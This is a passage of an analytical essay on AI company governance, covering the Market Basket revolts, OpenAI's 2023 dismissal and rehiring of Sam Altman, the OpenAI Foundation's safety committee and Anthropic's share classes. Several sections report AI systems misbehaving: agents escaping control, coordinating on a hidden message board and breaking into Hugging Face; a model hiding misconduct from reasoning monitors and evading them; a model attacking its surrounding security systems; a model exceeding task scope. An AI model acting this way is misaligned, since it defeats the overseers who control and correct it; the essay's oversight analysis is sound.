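A third of the seats is not enough to outvote united shareholders, so these results may not show what happens when workers have more power. But Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer also found small effects when Finland gave workers representation in 1991. Voluntary departures did not change, and the researchers' interviews and surveys suggested that representation did more to help people share information than to give workers power. An AI company's board might value that information more than an extra vote, since an employee director could tell the other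 directors about a failed safety test that managers had played down.

Neither study measured whether worker directors stopped dangerous products or protected a board's decision from a revolt. Worker directors might make a revolt less likely, because staff would hear the board's reasons from someone they had elected. They could also make it harder to keep a planned dismissal secret. Employees whose savings depend on the share price might well elect directors who oppose halts.

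### Preparing for a revolt

An interim chief executive keeps the company running after a dismissal, but Market Basket's experience in 2014 is evidence that naming one does not prevent a revolt. The choice of person may matter, since Thornton and Gooch, who took over in 2014, came from outside the company, while the interim chief executive in 2025 had been its chief financial officer for 27 years. An AI company's board could choose a senior researcher whom the staff already trust, if that person would not resign in sympathy with the dismissed chief executive.

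The evidence that having an explanation ready helps a board is weak. Both Market Basket boards complained that Demoulas would not accept oversight, but only one faced a walkout. The second board had records of specific requests and refusals, which helped it in court and may have helped with employees. It also made at least one careless claim. A director told a reporter that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather "burn it all down" than not be in charge, but later admitted at trial to not knowing the source. Directors who dismiss someone for a lack of candor need to avoid mistakes like that.

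Suspending the chief executive with pay gives a board time to investigate before it makes a final decision. It worked at Market Basket, where Demoulas could not have started a rival chain over the summer. At an AI company, competitors could use a three-month suspension to recruit the chief executive's supporters.

The Market Basket case and Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model of worker runs offer some support for promises about pay, and the model specifically supports paying more to employees who stay. A general assurance about pay would be less convincing at an AI company, because the board can promise salaries and bonuses but not what the shares will be worth.

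Before an emergency, the board could check whether a buyer of employees' shares may withdraw if the chief executive leaves, and try to negotiate a sale that goes ahead anyway, perhaps at a lower price fixed in advance. It could also promise that shares will keep vesting during a safety halt. No company seems to have tested such terms in an employee revolt. Buyers would probably pay less for shares on these terms, so employees would receive less money even if the board never ordered a halt.

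## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had made few preparations of this kind when they dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back. We know more about those days than about most boardroom fights because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued the company and its leaders. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and made public text messages, company documents and sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

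The messages and documents date from the time of the events. The testimony is weaker evidence, because the witnesses gave it about two years or more later and several had money or a reputation at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, held shares in the company worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle who was telling the truth about the dismissal.

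### Who held what before the dismissal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Investors had no vote on the board's membership, and its independent directors held no shares in the commercial arm. Investors were warned in a 2018 term sheet, one of the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, that the directors' duties ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit" and that an investment should be thought of "in the spirit of a donation."

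The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority of six is four, so the independent directors could not dismiss Altman without Sutskever.

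Several other directors had left, and those who remained could not agree on replacements. They had considered four AI safety researchers, according to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, which quotes the depositions. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with a commercial background and contributed significantly to the deadlock. Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. The removal became feasible only after the departures left a board on which most members were not "obviously friendly" with Altman.

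Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat or vote on the board, and its power came from contracts. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, a 2023 agreement gave Microsoft 49% of OpenAI's profits, up to a cap, and rights to everything OpenAI developed except artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence). OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for computing power, and press reports at the time said Microsoft had yet to deliver much of its latest $10 billion investment.

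OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging a purchase that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion, nearly three times its value at the start of the year. If the dismissal scared off the buyers, employees stood to lose a great deal of money within weeks.

### From Thursday to Wednesday

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field) includes this document and many of the text messages that followed.

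Part of the case against Altman was a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying." Sutskever testified that he wrote it at the independent directors' request, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it only to those directors, using a form of disappearing email. He believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

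OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal on Friday. The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and that it had lost confidence in him, but it gave no examples. Brockman lost his seat on the board and was meant to stay on as president, but he quit that afternoon. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people were leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

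McCauley testified that the directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

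Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Most of these details are supported only by his recollection.

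By Sunday some of the directors seemed to be looking for a compromise. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration," which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had turned down. By then Murati was helping Altman, although the board had appointed her to replace him. Their messages indicate that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew.

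The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, that night. It said in a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision" and that Altman's lack of transparency had kept it from supervising the company properly. Murati described the situation to Altman as "directionally very bad" when he asked her at about 2:30 on Monday morning how things were going.

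On Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit, and it offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. Heath describes a text in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost of paying these employees for their OpenAI shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Even the lower figure was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. According to California Insider, Nadella later testified that he made the offer to prevent OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment.

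The same day, employees sent the board a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Murati was the first to sign. Press reports put the number of signatures at about 500 on Monday morning and above 700 soon afterwards, out of roughly 770 employees. Field gives a final figure of more than 750, which would be about 97% of the staff.

Sutskever signed too. He said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. But his change of mind did not give Altman's side a majority, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him three to one. Investors and employees had no legal way to remove them, so at least two of the three had to agree before Altman could come back.

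They did so late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI later confirmed that the new board would also have a non-voting observer from Microsoft.

| Director | Position on the dismissal | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
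| Sam Altman | Dismissed | Chief executive again, but not a director until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Removed as chairman | President again, but not a director |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted for it, then changed sides | Left the board, and left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for it | Left the board |

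Altman therefore made some concessions. He returned without a board seat and accepted an independent review of what had happened, and one of the directors who had dismissed him remained. However, Microsoft had a say in choosing the new directors. According to WIRED, Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates. They vetoed at least two, though Nadella described their input as suggestions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

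### Why the directors dismissed Altman

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. Both had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, so they were not ideal judges of whether he should have been dismissed. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's ability to be impartial about Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question either man's independence.

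WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of AI development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately in public and had acted within their discretion. It also found that they had moved fast, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond.

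The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." On that finding, the directors could reasonably have kept him, but they were not necessarily wrong to dismiss him.

Former directors have given fuller accounts. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern, which involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). She said she had learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. In her deposition, McCauley agreed with a lawyer that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

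- Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a review by the safety board.
- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should leave the board.
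- He said, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had told him a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

Altman disputes the accusation that he was dishonest. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the conflict partly to misunderstandings.

Four of the six incidents concern safety reviews or safety expertise. They can be reconciled with WilmerHale's finding if the directors no longer believed what Altman told them about safety checks but were not worried about any particular model. McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." A board in that position can't know whether it needs to halt a model, so the dismissal was partly an attempt to get reliable information.

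Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because the directors did not halt any work or tell employees that a product might hurt people. Employees had to choose between a successful chief executive and a vague accusation that he had not been candid. They might have reacted differently to a failed safety test, particularly as some of them had joined OpenAI to work on safety. But with a halt, the company would have lost sales as well as its leader, and the staff might have fought it just as hard.

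### Whether any board could have held out

One explanation for the reversal is that employees and Microsoft had the real authority, so any board would have lost. Employees had a lucrative share sale to protect and an offer of new jobs with Altman. In the tipping-point model of departures, an offer to hire everyone makes a mass exit much more likely. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, reports Murati's testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought the company would be destroyed.

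Microsoft's contract made the threat worse for directors who cared about safety. If the staff had moved, they could probably have continued much the same research, since Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company and had no say over the people building the next model. Even directors willing to let OpenAI collapse had a reason to settle, because its collapse would not have stopped the work. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who is close to Musk, testified that Nadella had described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them."

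Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Altman told them after his return that "we didn't lose a single employee," and the three researchers who had resigned came back. Microsoft might have balked at paying $25 billion. Murati was not sure everyone would go to Microsoft, since she asked Nadella to show support publicly so that researchers would not leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's company. It is also hard to see why D'Angelo kept his board seat while Altman and Brockman lost theirs if Altman's side could have dictated terms.

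Murati's role is the hardest fact to reconcile with this explanation. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and agreed to replace him, but then put her name at the top of the letter demanding his return. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had influenced the decision. The board therefore had no credible ally inside the company. This case doesn't show whether employees would still have revolted if their new chief executive had said that she shared the directors' concerns.

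### Whether better preparation would have saved the decision

Another explanation is that the board could have won if it had handled the dismissal better. WilmerHale's criticisms support this, as does Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. According to WIRED, he also complained that the board's legal advice "wasn't very good." He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of what Altman had been less than candid about.

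The directors had not secured Murati's support before they appointed her. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by speaking up. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind." A more experienced board would probably have asked her before the vote what she was willing to say to the staff, and chosen someone else if she was unwilling to say anything. Market Basket's directors prepared for months before the 2025 dismissal and did not face a walkout.

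But OpenAI's directors might have lost their majority if they had spent three months planning carefully. If one of the four had changed their mind before the vote, the board would have split 3–3. Toner testified that Altman and Brockman had tried in April 2023 to get D'Angelo off the board, for reasons she found unconvincing. That autumn Sutskever himself supported asking Toner to leave, at least for a time, after she published an article that he recalled as praising Anthropic.

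The directors could have explained themselves better once Altman was gone, because secrecy no longer protected them. Their Sunday statement was barely more specific than Friday's. A few concrete examples might have made some employees hesitate to sign the letter. But the directors had not checked much of their material, and an error would have damaged them further. Altman mentioned the possibility of "crazy lawsuits" in his texts, so the directors may also have been thinking about what they could prove in court.

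Sutskever's change of mind is the main difficulty for this explanation. For a year he had wanted Altman removed, and he had written the 52-page memo, so he already knew the reasons for the decision. He still abandoned it within three days. He testified that he was worried about the company, not about his shares, which were worth about $4 billion at the time. If the threat of collapse persuaded him more than his own memo did, it would probably have persuaded many employees too, even if they had read the memo.

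### Whether the reversal corrected a mistake

It is also possible that the board was wrong and its opponents corrected its mistake. After reading WilmerHale's findings, the new board endorsed Altman's return and unanimously declared that he and Brockman were the right leaders. Four months had passed by then, and OpenAI had kept its staff and customers.

Sutskever's deposition reflects badly on the old board. He wrote in his memo that Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. He also named several people in the memo who could confirm other incidents, but he did not speak to them, and as far as he knew the other directors did not either. "It didn't occur to me," he said, and he testified that he had since learned "the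 critical importance of firsthand knowledge." He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review.

The directors may still have been right. Murati stood by her criticisms in 2026 and testified that the problems continued after Altman's return. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was true.

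The timing is the strongest evidence against the view that the board reversed itself to correct a mistake. The board agreed to rehire Altman on November 21, before anyone had investigated whether its accusations were true. It hired WilmerHale on December 8 and announced the findings in March. The CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that a board should have the courage to reverse a decision based on bad information, but will almost always lose credibility if it does so mainly because of outside pressure. OpenAI's board seems to have yielded to pressure. Rehiring Altman may have been the right decision, but the same pressure would have worked just as well if every accusation had been true.

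### What one case can support

The OpenAI case shows that legal control is not enough for a board to stop a company, and the messages and testimony give a fairly convincing account of how the directors lost. Employees' threat to leave en masse split the board, and the directors made that threat stronger by appointing an interim chief executive who did not support them and by giving employees almost no reasons for the dismissal.

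One case is weak evidence of how often a board would lose. Suppose someone starts by treating every probability that such a dismissal will last, from 0% to 100%, as equally plausible. Laplace's rule of succession then estimates that probability as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases and s is the number in which the dismissal lasted. With no cases the estimate is 50%, and OpenAI's reversal lowers it to 33%. Adding Market Basket's failure in 2014 and its success in 2025 raises it to 40%. Because these are famous cases and not a random sample, the figures only illustrate how much each new case still changes the estimate.

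The crisis may also have made it harder for later boards to stop their companies. Employees at other AI companies now know that a letter signed by nearly everyone can bring back a chief executive within days, and rivals know that offering to hire the whole staff can help. The CLS Blue Sky Blog warns that the episode could embolden employees elsewhere to defy their boards, and compares it to "informal unionization without the actual union." OpenAI's own directors have worked under different rules since the company restructured in 2025.

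## The OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and kept it under the control of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because OpenAI began as a charity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After a year of review and negotiation, Delaware agreed not to object to a plan that left the nonprofit in charge, and California signed a memorandum with similar terms.

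### What the attorneys general obtained

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors as long as it holds these shares, and it can also remove them. It owned only 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calculates that the stake may have fallen to about 22% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, though the Foundation kept its right to choose the directors. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), considers it unusual for a minority owner to have this much oversight.

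The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, to change its stated mission or, except in some acquisitions, to create new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. It must notify California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to weaken their rights. The notice leaves time for a lawsuit but doesn't give the attorney general a veto.

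On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests, so an OpenAI director who votes for an expensive halt has a stronger legal defense. However, OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety or security issue, and a director who wanted to consider those interests could argue that a particular decision was commercial.

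The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release," in the words of the Delaware Department of Justice. The memorandum also required the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of that contract, but OpenAI has not published it.

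The committee began with much less power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four members. That September, the board gave the committee authority to oversee the company's safety practices, and Altman left the committee.

The committee's power over training is less clear than its power over releases. The memorandum lets it oversee safety in "model development and deployment" and require measures to reduce risk, which could plausibly include pausing a training run. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and a lawyer for the company could argue that the committee has no power to go further. The unpublished contract may settle this.

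OpenAI's worst safety failure of 2026 came in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so a committee that could only halt releases would have had no release to block.

### How Astra reached the public

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

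OpenAI's own staff measure the risk, with help from experts. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The model had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that it had seen the answers during training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

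The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, then recommends what safeguards the model needs. Astra's safeguards included training it to refuse harmful requests. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

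OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, as chief executive, or a designee makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision and can demand more safeguards or halt the release.

OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on September 1 and released the model two days later. Its posts about Astra from August 18, September 1 and September 3 do not mention the committee, so they don't show whether the committee examined the model closely or received a short briefing.

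The committee also had no settled standard for judging Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, points out that the policy did not specify how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI was supposed to specify this before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, it had not done so when it rated Astra Critical, and was improvising the safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the policy.

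The committee's right to go beyond the thresholds could be useful, as one of Astra's weaknesses shows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, which monitors read to catch bad behavior. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A rating for cyberattack skills does not measure that problem, but the committee could have delayed the release over it.

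The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. In California, a developer that breaks such a framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain objects that the Frontier Governance Framework is weaker than the voluntary policy, because it applies mostly to models used outside the company and omits a commitment to stop developing Critical models. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

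### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has had eleven directors since September 2026, and nine of them also sit on the commercial company's board. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are specialists in AI safety. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get. Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September. The Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer of the commercial board.

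Delaware had given OpenAI a year to have at least two directors who served only the Foundation, and Christiano's appointment met that deadline. California, however, calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, which might mean someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. If so, one of the nine would still have to leave the commercial board.

The overlap could decide whether a halt lasts. The Foundation's board created the committee and can ordinarily change its members or its powers. Under the memorandum, California's attorney general must receive advance notice of any material change to those powers but need not consent to it. If all eleven directors vote, six make a majority, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of at least four of the nine to stop the others from undoing a halt.

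Several of the nine have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties do not show how anyone would vote, since a customer might want a dangerous model delayed. But the commercial board decides which of its own members count as independent, and the company's compliance chief helps train the nine in their duties to the Foundation.

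Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she doubts that directors who sit on both boards can ignore the money. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said. Lévesque (2026) is more pessimistic and argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all end up favoring financial interests, whatever their legal structure.

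The Foundation has a financial interest of its own. At the March 2026 valuation, a 22% stake was worth about $190 billion, so a halt that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the Foundation about $19 billion. The rule against considering stockholders' interests is meant to keep directors from weighing that loss in safety decisions. But the Foundation funds medical research and other charitable work, and a director could sincerely believe that losing $19 billion for it would harm the mission.

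### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." It had held up others by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

A delay that nobody resists doesn't show that the committee could stop a release against opposition. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the two requests to tell which. The low number of requests could also reflect caution elsewhere in the company. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't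 quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in early September. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the Foundation employees and resources without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it reasonably needs. Taylor's testimony suggests the board has seen little need to use its right to this help for safety. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that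 "ensures safety."

### The committee and the agents that escaped

The Hugging Face incident tested whether warnings would reach the committee in time. OpenAI's staff had several chances to act before the break-in. The team that saw the unauthorized traffic in late May also noticed agents using an improvised message board. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations within days, and the agents broke into Hugging Face soon after.

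Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these warnings, but it seems unlikely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board. If they had not heard about it after more than a month, the committee's part-time directors probably had not either.

The committee had a clearer role after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that the committee was overseeing the investigation and receiving regular briefings on new controls that slowed research. OpenAI later promised to review the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. But its long August 26 account does not mention the committee, even where it describes a pause in training and the conditions for resuming work.

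The same account promises clearer rules on who can stop a training run and approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Leaving this to staff makes sense, because no board committee could meet that quickly. A committee could still decide whether to restart work, a slower decision that commercial pressure is more likely to affect. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee has that power.

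California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the commercial company on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its August account, OpenAI said its own security alert on July 19 led staff to the agents. That was still three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

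Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the committee had not heard about most of them, it could not have judged how serious the problem was. If it had, it is unclear why testing continued. The allegations are unproven. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

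Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The penalties could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation would total $200,000 per defendant, though the court could count violations differently. The suit also asks for profits from the alleged violations and for court orders to change how OpenAI works, which would matter more. Naming the Foundation in the suit gives its directors a reason to fear doing too little, whereas in 2023 the pressure on OpenAI's board came almost entirely from people who thought it had done too much.

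### Compared with the board of 2023

| | November 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's directors | 6, of whom 3 worked at OpenAI | 11, of whom 1 works at OpenAI |
| Who can halt a release | The full board | A committee whose chair is not on the commercial board |
| Investors' role in appointing directors | None | None |
| Attorneys general | General powers over charities | Also written commitments, regular meetings and advance notice of some changes |
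| Value of the company | About $86 billion in a planned share sale | $852 billion in March 2026 |

The new structure fixes some of the weaknesses the board had when it dismissed Altman. A larger board is less likely to lose its majority because one person changes sides. The committee can also delay a model without removing a popular leader, so directors who distrust what they hear about safety can withhold approval until they see the evidence.

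Altman is again a director of both the company he runs and the nonprofit that supervises it. The committee's power over releases does not let it dismiss him. The commercial board could dismiss him, but if all nine members voted, five would have to support it.

None of the 2025 terms prevents employees from leaving together or a rival from hiring them. The company is worth about ten times as much as in November 2023, so many employees probably have more to lose from a halt. They might not revolt over a short delay, since they would keep their jobs and their chief executive. A long halt to the release of OpenAI's main model while competitors released theirs could threaten employees' shares and work.

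A stock market listing would change some of these pressures. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation could keep its Class N shares after a listing, but the coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that it will, and that the committee's contract will survive. Employees would no longer need the company to arrange sales of their shares, so a board decision could not cancel their only chance to sell. But they would see the cost of a halt in the share price as soon as the news came out. So would every director who has a duty to stockholders on all matters except safety.

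## Anthropic's trust, founders' votes and employee votes

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, pricing its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers got a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in who runs it. A trust elects most of the directors, the seven founders hold just over half of the general votes, and employees can vote on a few questions. Outside stockholders therefore cannot vote out the board if it orders an emergency stop. The founders are a more serious obstacle to a stop, since they run the company and two of them sit on the board.

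### What each class of share can do

The preliminary prospectus for the listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders, including the founders | General matters, at one vote a share and 49.9% of the total | Yes |
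| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

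Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on the company's directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4%, together more than a quarter of the company. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. That would not threaten the founders' control, because the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

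The single Class F share belongs to a limited liability company owned by the founders, who include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares. These figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares in all, so the seven founders own roughly 10% of the company, but they cast more than half of the votes. They could give away nearly all their stock without losing that majority, and each has pledged to give away 80%.

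While all seven founders remain, four must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so the Amodeis need two of the others. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary stockholders decide the result.

The founders' voting power is much newer than the trust. Anthropic was still asking its stockholders to approve the founders' special shares in the run-up to the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

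### How the trust got its seats

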